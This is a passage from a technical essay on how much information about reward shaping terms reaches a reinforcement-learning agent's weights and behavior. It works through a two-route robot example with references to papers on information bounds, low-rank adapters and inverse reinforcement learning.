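where V(s_t) is the critic's prediction. Here the return is the correct answer that the network learns to reproduce, rather than a multiplier. A critic therefore holds information about reward in a much more direct form than a policy does.

Even so, a critic's predictions can stop reflecting the penalty. Its prediction at S is an average over the routes the robot actually takes. At the start of training, with p = 0.5, the accurate prediction is about 0.483. Once the robot always takes the long route, it is 0.6561, whatever the size of the penalty that trained the robot to avoid the short one. The prediction at W doesn't include the penalty either, because the robot has already received it on entering W. Apart from traces of earlier training,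 a well-trained critic of this kind no longer reflects p. It does reflect the progress bonus, which raises the prediction at S from 0.6561 to 0.9561.

If the critic is a separate network, its contents matter little after training, since the robot can act without it and designers can delete it. Designers can also train the policy without a critic, for example by using the average return of several attempts as the baseline.

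Many systems instead let the policy and the critic share their early layers, which saves computation. Let h(s) be the activations of the last shared layer. The policy computes its action scores from h(s), and the critic computes

V(s) = w · h(s) + b

where w and b are the critic's own weights. When the critic makes an error, the gradient adjusts w and b and then continues back into the shared layers, changing h(s) so that it becomes more useful for predicting returns. A designer who later deletes w and b leaves h(s) as it was. Somebody with access to the activations might be able to fit a new w and b and recover much of the critic's prediction.

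The policy is still reward-blind in this arrangement, but it acts partly on features that were learned because they helped predict return. Such a policy may not have all the information in the reward, because the critic learns from returns, which sum the penalty, the bonus and the reward for reaching G, and the policy may not use the features that the critic needed.

A Q-network keeps return predictions in the part of the system that acts. It outputs a predicted return Q(s, a) for every action available in a state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest one. Training moves each output toward the target

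r + γ max_a' Q(s', a')

which is the reward just earned plus the discounted value of the best next action. With no penalty and no bonus, an accurate Q-network would output 0.81 for the short route at S and 0.6561 for the long one. With the progress bonus, it would output 1.11 and 0.9561. The gap is 0.1539 in both cases, so the robot makes the same choice, but the network's outputs now differ by the 0.3 that the bonus added.

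With the penalty of 0.5 restored, the Q-network's outputs become 0.61 for the short route and 0.9561 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route. An analyst who knew the layout, the discount factor and the reward at G could calculate that the long route should be worth 0.6561 and attribute the extra 0.3 to a bonus. If the analyst also guessed that the bonus was potential-based, they could calculate that the short route should be worth 1.11 and that the output falls short of this by p. Unlike the critic, the Q-network keeps a separate output for the route the robot no longer takes, but that output will be accurate only if the robot tried the route often enough during training.

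A Q-network's outputs are still sums over the rest of the episode. With no bonus, the short route has a value of 0 under either a penalty of 0.81 or a termination rule, so neither the network's outputs at S nor θ can be used to tell which one was applied.

A model that predicts each reward separately can distinguish them. MuZero, which DeepMind built to play board games and Atari video games, plans with a learned model of its environment. One output of that model, the reward head, predicts the immediate reward for each move the system evaluates. In the robot's building, with a penalty of 0.81 and no bonus, an accurate reward head would output −0.81 for the move into W and, later, 1 for the move into G. Under the termination rule, it would output 0 for the move into W, and no reward would follow.

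With the bonus and a penalty of 0.5, the prediction for entering W would be 0.12 − 0.5 = −0.38. This prediction is closer to the original design than any return is, because it covers one move rather than a whole route, but it still combines two terms that the reward code lists on separate lines. MuZero's planner also adds up predicted rewards when it compares moves, so the agent can use its own reward predictions to choose moves without ever receiving a reward as an input.

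In the table, "critic" means whatever part of the system predicts returns.

| Algorithm | Where the reward enters | What remains after the critic is discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient without a critic | It scales the gradient of log π | Action preferences (there is no critic to discard) |
| Policy gradient with a separate critic | It is the critic's training target and scales the policy's update through the advantage | Action preferences |
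| Policy gradient with a critic that shares layers | As with a separate critic, but the critic's errors also change the shared layers | Action preferences, plus shared features that training adjusted to predict returns |
| Q-network | It is part of the training target for each output | Nothing that can act, since the return predictions choose the actions |
| Model-based agent such as MuZero | It is the training target for the reward head and part of the target for return predictions | The policy and reward heads, plus internal features that training adjusted to predict rewards and returns |

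## How much information about the reward can enter the weights

The algorithms in the table store information about the reward in different places, but all of them get it from the numbers that the reward function returned during training. Those numbers limit how much information about the reward the weights can contain.

### The information bound

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about a quantity in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely values has 3. Let D stand for facts about the designers, including which reward function they chose, and θ for the weights. The mutual information I(D; θ) is the number of bits by which knowing θ would, on average, reduce an observer's uncertainty about D.

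Let r be the full list of reward values from training, and let X be everything else that went into it: the starting weights, the tasks, the environment and the random draws. Given X, the training algorithm computes the weights from r, so the designers' choices can reach the weights only along the chain

D → r → updates → θ

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about the signal's source. For this chain it gives

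I(D; θ | X) ≤ I(D; r | X) ≤ H(r | X)

where the vertical bar means "for an observer who already knows X". The weights cannot gain more information through the reward channel than the reward values carry.

Suppose an observer of the two-route robot thinks p is equally likely to be any of eight values. If the robot never enters W during training, no reward value depends on p, so the weights contain no information about it. After one trip through W, the weights can contain up to 3 bits of information about p. More trips don't raise this limit, because 3 bits are enough to identify p exactly.

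The bound covers only the reward channel. Without the assumption that the observer knows X, it becomes

I(D; θ) ≤ I(D; X) + H(r | X)

The new term, I(D; X), is the information about the designers in the tasks, the observations and the starting weights. It includes information from a floor plan with desks in one room and from everything a language model read before reinforcement learning began. The term would stay the same size even if the designers set every reward to zero.

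A termination rule can enter the weights partly through this second channel. When an episode ends at W, the robot gets no observations from the cells beyond W. A network that is also trained to predict its next observation could learn the rule from those missing observations, even if every reward were zero.

### Bits per episode

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies the same inequality to a single episode of policy-gradient training. Given the current weights and the training history, only the advantage, Adv, depends on the reward function R, so it limits what the update G can reveal about R:

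I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

If the advantage can take B different values, an episode supplies at most log₂ B bits, however large the network is. A single pass/fail score supplies at most 1 bit, and only when the policy succeeds half the time. A policy that succeeds once in 100 attempts gets about 0.08 bits per episode on average, and one that never succeeds gets none. Supervised training on text gives feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), so the maximum grows with the length of the text.

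In the lab's experiments on MATH, a set of competition math problems, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per attempt, that comes to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That is about 5.3 million attempts, so also about 5.3 million bits.

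If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each of a model's weight matrices and trains a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter for the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. In reinforcement learning on MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this adapter matched full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. In supervised training, low-rank adapters did worse than full fine-tuning once the data exceeded their capacity.

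These results fit the one-bit estimate but do not measure how many bits training used. Three million parameters could easily hold 320,000 bits, and probably several times that. The lab also calls its figure an upper bound that may apply only to policy gradients, since an algorithm that learns to predict observations could extract more information from each episode.

The robot's reward code is roughly 200 characters long, or 1,600 bits at eight bits per character, so a channel of 320,000 bits could carry it about 200 times over. The number of bits per episode alone therefore doesn't rule out that a policy has learned the details of a shaping design.

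### Training with 13 parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) gives a much tighter limit. Its method, TinyLoRA, breaks each frozen weight matrix into its dominant directions and adjusts how the matrix combines them. Fixed random matrices determine the possible adjustments, and training sets only a short list of numbers that scale them. Many layers can share one list, so the whole update can shrink to a single number.

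Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that trained 13 parameters, stored in 26 bytes. Supervised training with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, and Morris and colleagues give two. In their text, the untrained model scores 76%, which is the baseline to use with the 91% and 83% figures because it comes from the same comparison. In their table of results from training on harder problems, the same model scores 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training with 13 parameters, but the 88.2% is taken from earlier work. Against that baseline, the gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K would be about 3 points rather than 15, and supervised training would have made the model worse.

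The harder tests in that table better show what 13 parameters can do. Training them raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. That is about two-thirds of the full gain, although the figures for the untrained and fully trained models again come from the earlier work.

Anyone who has the original model and the fixed matrices can rebuild the trained model from those 26 bytes, so training added at most 208 bits of information, about the reward or anything else. On GSM8K, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the pass/fail scores could have carried up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the adapter could hold.

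Morris and colleagues suggest that so few bits help so much because reinforcement learning separates useful information from noise. Features of an answer that affect the reward vary with it, while the other features cancel out over many fresh samples. A supervised learner has no reward to distinguish them, so it has to treat every token of a demonstration as worth imitating. Morris and colleagues also theorize that the model already contained the knowledge it needed for these problems, and that training changed only the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer.

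Two of their findings support the second explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach their best performance, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems, which would leave less for reinforcement learning to add.

All of these experiments were in mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also used TinyLoRA for programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning with an ordinary adapter, then trained a student with a tiny adapter to imitate the teacher, and rounded each of the student's parameters to one of five levels. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics,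 imitation gave about 10% higher training rewards than training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning. The student had feedback on every token, so here a rich training signal produced a very small update.

### Shaping adds bits and summing removes them

The figure of one bit per episode assumes a single pass/fail score at the end. A researcher quoted in the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that this is a design choice rather than a property of reinforcement learning. Shaping usually departs from the single pass/fail score. A graded score can take many values, and a bonus or penalty at each step gives the algorithm a new number each time, so the maximum information per episode can grow with the episode's length.

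The ceiling may rise much more than the amount learned. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. With potential-based shaping, for example, the robot's progress bonus changes at almost every move, but it adds no information for an observer who knows Φ and the robot's path, because that observer can calculate every bonus in advance.

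How much information from a dense reward enters the weights also depends on how the algorithm combines the rewards. If the robot chose a move at every cell, each choice would have its own return G_t, and G_t − γG_{t+1} would equal the reward r_t. The updates together could then reflect each reward separately. But many systems for training language models sum the rewards for a response and use one advantage for the whole response.

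In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a response earns one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both score 1 and get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that adding rewards before this normalization maps many different combinations of rewards to the same advantage, which discards information about the trade-offs between them.

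Normalization can also erase the size of a penalty. Suppose the two-route robot trains on groups of four episodes, and in one group it takes each route twice. With p = 0.5, the returns are 0.31 for the short route and 0.6561 for the long one, and the normalized advantages are −1 and +1. With p = 5, the returns are −4.19 and 0.6561, but the advantages are the same. This holds for any mix of routes, so every penalty above 0.1539 leads to exactly the same final θ if the random draws are the same. The eight possible values of p had an entropy of 3 bits, but the weights can now contain at most 1 bit about p, namely whether it is large enough to make the long route better.

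This loss of information can hurt training, so engineers have a reason to reduce it. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which preserves more of the distinctions between combinations of rewards. Improving training this way also lets more information about the reward design into the updates.

If denser rewards put more information into the weights, they might need larger adapters. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford student project, compared one score per answer, one per reasoning step and one per token. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in all three cases. With one score per answer, accuracy was 55.0% at rank 1 and 55.3% with full fine-tuning. Training with one score per step later collapsed, as the model wrote more and more steps until it stopped giving answers.

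Gernitis concludes that the information in the reward does not determine how large an adapter has to be, but the evidence is weak. The project used one small model, 100 training steps, three random seeds and 100 test problems. With 16 answers per step, the single-score runs supplied at most about 1,600 bits of pass/fail information, far too little to fill even a rank-1 adapter. Accuracy on mathematics problems is also a poor measure of how much of a dense reward the weights have stored.

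### Storing knowledge and selecting it

Ord estimates that next-token training supplies up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits later on. He puts reinforcement learning at less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning problems and less than 1 bit per million on the longest agent tasks. But he points out that bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment has very little value. He suspects that the shortage of bits mainly limits how broadly a model learns, and that it can still become very good at the tasks it trains on.

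The bits in a reward concern what the model's designers chose to reward, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text have nothing to do with those designers. Even a small number of reward bits could therefore reveal a good deal about the design.

A small number of bits can also convey a complex idea if the model already has the relevant concepts. Singling out a hypothesis with prior probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so ten bits are enough to pick one out of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and three are enough for a hypothesis that the model already gives a probability of 1/8. Describing from scratch a workplace with people in it who could be hurt would take far more than 208 bits, but selecting that idea in a model that already has it might take fewer than ten.

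If a language model controlled the robot, its training text would have covered offices, robots and safety rules, and the penalty on W could strengthen an existing tendency to keep away from people at work. In the one-weight policy, the same penalty can only make the short route less likely. An outside observer might learn the same number of bits about the designers from either set of weights. The information bound limits only that number, not what the system can do with the information.

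Even so, a language model might not arrive at the right idea. As in CoinRun, the reward would not distinguish between two rules that lead to the same behavior, here "keep away from people" and "keep out of W". The model's earlier training may determine which of them gets stronger. Whether the model could use or report such an idea is a separate question.

Experiments show that the effect of random rewards can depend heavily on the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models by coin toss and proved that such a reward carries zero bits about which answers are correct. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. At the end of the first phase, which used mostly web text, random rewards raised accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Early in the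 next phase, which used more carefully selected and task-focused text, the average gain was 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

That second average came mainly from four of eight runs. The effect was also unstable, with the average change across 12 versions from the later phase ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Still, some runs improved greatly even though the reward gave no information about correctness, so performance gains are a poor measure of how many bits a reward supplied.

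The prompt gave the model some information that the reward did not. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction had conveyed the researchers' wish for step-by-step arithmetic, and because it is part of X, the bound on the reward does not cover it.

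They also trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards. With one set of responses, the version from the end of the first phase gained 2.9 points on average and the slightly later version gained 13.7. Since the rewards were the same, the difference came from the starting weights. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on knowledge about designers, which would give the same shaped rewards to a model trained on text about people and to one that wasn't.

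## What a trained agent's behavior reveals about the shaping terms

An analyst who cannot read the reward file or inspect the network can still try to infer the robot's reward function from the route it takes. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The basic difficulty is that different reward functions can produce the same behavior. The robot's progress bonus is an extreme case, because it has no effect on the route once training is complete.

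### Why a potential-based bonus disappears

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a term of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, take an episode that passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_n and add up the discounted bonuses:

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0)

Every state between the first and the last contributes twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters it and a minus sign when the agent leaves. The two contributions are the same size, so they cancel and the sum telescopes. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s_0) remains. That number depends only on where the agent started, so it cannot favor one policy over another.

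In the robot's case Φ(S) is −0.3, so it should collect exactly 0.3 on either route. The bonuses on the short route are 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, and discounting them gives 0.12 + 0.099 + 0.081 = 0.30. The long route starts with a step away from G, so its first bonus is −0.06. The rest are 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, and the discounted total is again 0.30.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), prove the theorem using action values. If Q(s, a) is the expected return of an action in the original task, its expected return in the shaped task is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions does not change. This holds for any policy, not only optimal ones, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original. Klassen also notes that the ideal potential is the optimal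 expected return from each state, which would make learning easy. Designers who could write that potential would already know how good every position in the building is, but the finished robot's route would not reveal this knowledge.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added term that is not potential-based may change which policies are optimal. In a particular environment, though, many of these terms are harmless. For example, a penalty of 0.1 on W is not potential-based, but the short route remains better. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that harmless terms of this kind exist in every non-trivial environment, and propose a method that corrects a bonus only when it would change which actions are best.

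Experiments by Forbes and colleagues also suggest why designers may prefer bonuses that change an agent's behavior. They tested earlier methods for making an exploration bonus safe in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent rarely earns any points. None did better than the uncorrected bonus, which pays the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. But they recount that agents trained with the uncorrected bonus tend to seek out danger, a habit that researchers named "dancing with skulls". Someone who watched such an agent could reasonably suspect a bonus for novelty, just as the circling bicycle revealed a bonus for progress.

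### What a penalty leaves in the robot's behavior

With a penalty p on W, the short route is worth 0.81 − p and the long one 0.6561, so an optimal robot's choice of route reveals only whether p is above or below 0.1539. For example, the robot takes the long route whether the penalty is 0.2 or 5.

More choices would reveal more, up to a limit. A deterministic policy that picks one of k actions in each of n states can take only kⁿ forms, so its behavior can supply at most n log₂ k bits about the reward, which is one bit for the robot.

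An analyst could narrow the range by watching optimal robots that the designers had trained with the same reward in other buildings, where the detours had different lengths. If the detour took seven moves, the robot would accept any penalty below 0.2786 rather than go around. With a ten-move detour, the threshold would be 0.4226. But the short route is never worth more than 0.81, so the analyst could not distinguish a penalty of 1 from a penalty of 5, however long the detour.

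Many training algorithms produce less rigid policies, and those reveal more. Entropy regularization adds a bonus for unpredictable choices to the training objective, partly to keep the agent exploring. The best policy then takes every action with some probability, proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the temperature λ sets the strength of the bonus for unpredictability. For the robot,

π(short|S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.1539 − p)/λ))

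With λ = 0.1, the penalty shows up in how often the robot takes the short route.

| Penalty on W | Optimal robot | Entropy-regularized robot takes the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short route | 82% of the time |
| 0.2 | Long route | 39% of the time |
| 0.5 | Long route | 3% of the time |
| 0.81 | Long route | About once in 700 runs |
| 1 | Long route | About once in 4,700 runs |
| 5 | Long route | About once in 10²¹ runs |

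An analyst can run the formula backward. If the robot takes the short route with frequency f, then

p = 0.1539 − λ log(f/(1 − f))

With p = 0.5, a thousand runs would include about 30 trips through W, enough to estimate p with a typical error of about 0.02. With p = 1, a thousand runs would probably include none, and the analyst could conclude only that p is above about 0.7. The designers' strongest objections are therefore the hardest to measure, because the robot rarely does what they object to.

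The calculation also requires knowing the rest of the setup. A frequency of 3% fits a penalty of 0.33 at a temperature of 0.05, 0.5 at 0.1, and 0.85 at 0.2 equally well. If the reward at G were 2 rather than 1, a penalty of about 0.65 at a temperature of 0.1 would produce the same 3%.

### When the episode ends at W

Ending the episode at W makes the short route worth 0, as does a penalty of 0.81, so the entropy-regularized robot enters W about once in 700 runs under either design. An analyst who watched the robot only in this building could not tell which design it had trained on, no matter how many runs they saw.

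A second building might distinguish a penalty from a termination rule, because a penalty subtracts a fixed amount while a termination rule removes whatever reward the robot could have earned afterward. Suppose W were next to G, so that the short route took two moves instead of three, and the designers trained a new robot there. Under the penalty, the short route would be worth 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and the robot would take it about once in 290 runs. Under the termination rule, the route would still be worth nothing, and the rate would stay at about once in 700.

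A programming mistake can make the two designs easier to tell apart. The invariance theorem requires Φ to be zero wherever an episode ends. If the designers added the termination rule but left Φ(W) at −0.2, a robot that entered W would collect a bonus of only 0.12, while one that took the long route would still collect 0.30. The progress bonus would then affect the final behavior, which it should not do, and the robot would enter W about once in 4,300 runs, as if the penalty were 0.99.

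### Which rewards look the same

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalize this kind of comparison. They treat each source of data as a function of the true reward. Data from a source cannot distinguish two rewards if the function gives the same output for both. For most of the sources they study, they prove exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected even with unlimited data. For error-free comparisons between episodes, they prove only bounds on the set of undetectable changes.

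| What the analyst observes | Changes to the reward that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Every optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| An entropy-regularized policy | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward among the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Episodes from that policy | The same changes, plus any change to rewards for moves that the agent can never reach |
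| The exact return of every complete episode | Potential-based shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and any change to unreachable rewards |

The last row shows what the analyst loses by seeing only behavior. The robot's Φ is −0.3 at the start, which adds 0.3 to each of its returns. Anyone who could read the returns would find that extra 0.3, but the robot's movements contain no sign of it.

The second row includes a change that matters a great deal for learning about the designers. Suppose one visit to W in ten leads to a meeting with a person. The designers could set a penalty of 0.5 for entering W, or a penalty of 5 for meeting someone there and nothing otherwise. Either way, the average penalty for entering W is 0.5, so the trained robots behave identically. Yet the flat penalty suggests that the designers wanted the robot out of a certain room, while the penalty for meetings suggests that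 they were worried about people.

The two rewards no longer have the same average if the building changes. When W is busier and half of all visits lead to a meeting, the flat charge is still 0.5, but the other reward averages 2.5. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result. If an action has different possible results in a new environment, a reward that perfectly explains the old behavior can assign that action any average reward in the new one. An analyst who reconstructs a reward from one building therefore has no guarantee that it reflects what the designers would want in another.

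Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is often harmless. An engineer who wants a reward only to train a good policy can accept any reward with the same optimal policies. An analyst studying the designers needs more, because the analyst wants to know whether the reward reflects a dislike of a room or a concern for people.

These results are also limits for an ideal case, since they assume unlimited data and an agent that chooses its actions the way the analyst thinks it does. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely fit the assumed model of behavior exactly. An agent whose training stopped early, or that never visited part of the building, would not fit it either.

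### A reward with no goal in it

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write out every reward that fits a given entropy-regularized policy. At the optimum, the log-probability of an action, multiplied by λ, equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, minus the value of the current state. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

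where E[v(s')] is the average value of the next state. The policy determines the first term. The function v assigns a value to each state, and Cao and colleagues prove that the analyst may choose it freely, because every choice produces a reward for which the observed policy is optimal.

With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n of the reward's numbers undetermined.

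The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere. For the robot with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, this gives a reward of about −0.349 for the step into W, −0.003 for the first step of the long route, and 0 for every other move, including arriving at G. A robot trained on this reward would behave exactly like the original, even though the reward contains no goal or progress bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward myopic because an agent can follow it without looking ahead.

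So an analyst cannot tell from one entropy-regularized policy whether the designers rewarded reaching G or penalized the step into W. The analyst can infer even less from a perfectly optimal policy because, as Cao and colleagues observe, a constant reward makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behavior.

### Several environments or discount factors

An agent's policy doesn't fully determine its reward because the value of an action combines immediate and future reward. Cao and colleagues show that an analyst can often separate the two by observing two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors, or that act in environments that respond differently to their actions. If the discount factors or environments differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant added to every step, which doesn't affect behavior in a task that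 never ends.

Training with a second discount factor can reveal the progress bonus. At γ = 0.9, the bonuses on each route add up to 0.30, so the robot with p = 0.5 takes the short route 3% of the time with or without them. If the designers train a second robot with γ = 0.8 but leave the bonus values in the code unchanged, the bonuses add up to 0.272 on the short route and about 0.218 on the long one, which gives the short route an advantage of about 0.054. The second robot then takes the short route about 10% of the time, compared with 6% without the bonus. An analyst who knew p and λ could easily detect this difference in a thousand runs.

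*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping* makes the general point in the same terms.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an analyst who observes agents in two environments cannot identify the true reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same alternative reward. Both rewards would then explain both agents. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same problem with two or three environments, and with a single environment in which only the discount factor varies.

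The robot is too simple for the analyst to reconstruct its full reward. It makes one choice, so each training run gives the analyst one frequency, and the analyst has to assume most of the reward to work out the rest. An agent with several actions in every state would supply many more equations. Cao and colleagues warn that even then, small errors in the estimated policies can grow into large errors in the reward if the two environments are too similar.

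An outsider will seldom have two such agents, but the developer might, since engineers often try several discount factors while tuning a system. If those trial versions became public, they could reveal shaping terms that the released version alone would not.

A fixed deadline can sometimes take the place of a second agent. On the last step before the deadline, an agent weighs only the immediate reward and the final reward, while on earlier steps it also weighs what could happen in between. Cao and colleagues prove that the change in its behavior over time can determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout the episode, the analyst knows the final reward, and the agent can reach every state and affect its path in enough different ways.

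Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let the reward change from step to step, and the ambiguity returns. Their theorem covers entropy-regularized agents with a fixed time limit, including those with infinitely many states and actions. Two rewards produce the same distribution of episodes exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, apart from changes to zero-probability events. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only ambiguity for one agent in one environment, if the rewards depend only on the state and action. That condition excludes the choice between penalizing the agent for a room and penalizing it for a meeting.

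Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also ask how quickly an analyst could learn the rest. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of known terms, much as a designer might write it, and estimate the weights from n observed episodes. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. This rate assumes that every combination of weights affects behavior. A potential-based bonus violates that assumption, and the analyst can then estimate only the combinations that do. For the robot, if g is the reward at G, behavior determines only the combination 0.1539g − p. The paper is theoretical, and they say that experiments are still needed to show how the results apply to practical problems.

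### Recovering a language model's reward

For language models, a similar formula is available when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let x be a prompt, y a whole response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, training maximizes the average over responses of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

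where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the best policy is π*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

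r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when an analyst compares two responses to the same prompt. The difference in their rewards is β times the difference in their log-ratios. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same exponential form for entropy-regularized agents, but they do not use it to recover a language model's reward.

Suppose a language model plans the robot's trips. The reference model proposes the short route 80% of the time and the long one 20%. After training with β = 0.1, the model proposes the short route 10% of the time. If training reached the optimum, the reward for proposing the short route was lower than the reward for proposing the long one by 0.1 × [log(0.9/0.2) − log(0.1/0.8)], or about 0.36.

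This calculation requires the reference model. If that model had proposed the short route only 5% of the time, the same final behavior would mean that training had doubled the rate and that the reward favored the short route by about 0.07. An analyst who saw only the trained model would see a strong preference for the long route in both cases and could get the sign of the designers' reward wrong.

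The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. Suppose the designers stopped training when the model with the 80% starting rate still proposed the short route 40% of the time. The formula would give a difference of 0.18, half the true value. The analyst could not detect the error from the result, because every policy that gives each response a nonzero probability is the optimum for some reward. Real training runs also stop early, and changing how a network answers one prompt usually affects its answers to others. Some runs omit the penalty, in which case β is zero and the formula does not apply.

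Even at the optimum, the formula recovers only the total reward for a response. The log-ratio for each token combines that token's reward with the change in expected future reward. These changes telescope when summed over the whole response, as the robot's progress bonuses do. If designers gave a model 0.2 points for each of five reasoning steps, its final behavior would be the same as if they had given the full point at the end, as long as every response earned the same total under both schemes.

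*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz et al., 2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models that training had made less toxic, and extracted reward models from their behavior. The best of these predicted human preferences with roughly 80% accuracy. This is evidence that the models' outputs carry information about the goal of their training, but it is much weaker evidence about the original reward function, because many different rewards could agree with people's judgments that often. An analyst might also guess the goal of reducing toxicity from reading a few answers.

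### Recovering a penalty does not show that the policy knows it

If an analyst recovers p from a policy's behavior, the weights must contain information about p, because the behavior comes from the weights. But the analyst also uses facts that the policy may not have.

With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the robot's single weight θ settles at about −3.46. To recover the penalty from θ, the analyst needs the temperature, the discount factor, the lengths of both routes and the reward at G. The policy receives only the current cell, so it has no access to p or to any of these quantities. A penalty of 0.33 at a temperature of 0.05 would produce the same θ, and nothing in the policy distinguishes that training run from the actual one.

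A language model has far more information, but it faces a similar obstacle. To apply the log-ratio formula to itself, it would need the reference model's probabilities as well as its own, and training has overwritten the reference model's weights. If someone gave it both sets of probabilities and the value of β, it could do the calculation, but it would be learning about its reward the way any outside analyst could from the same data.

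An analyst's failure to infer the shaping terms from an agent's behavior also doesn't prove that the agent has no information about them. For example, a Q-network's outputs include the 0.3 from the progress bonus, even though the robot's route gives no indication of it.

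## What the course of training reveals that the final behavior does not

The invariance theorem is about optimal policies, but training passes through many suboptimal policies and often stops before it reaches an optimal one. The robot's progress bonus could therefore affect how the robot learns, even though it doesn't change the best route. Someone who watched the robot train, or saved its weights along the way, might find evidence of the bonus that the finished robot does not show.

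### The bonus as a baseline

With policy gradients, the bonus has less effect during training than one might expect. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted bonuses from step t onward telescope, and the shaped return is

G̃_t = G_t − Φ(s_t)

The subtracted number depends only on the state in which the robot chose its action, so it works like the baseline b(s_t). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that the bonus leaves the advantage unchanged for every policy. From any given weights, the expected update is therefore the same with or without the bonus.

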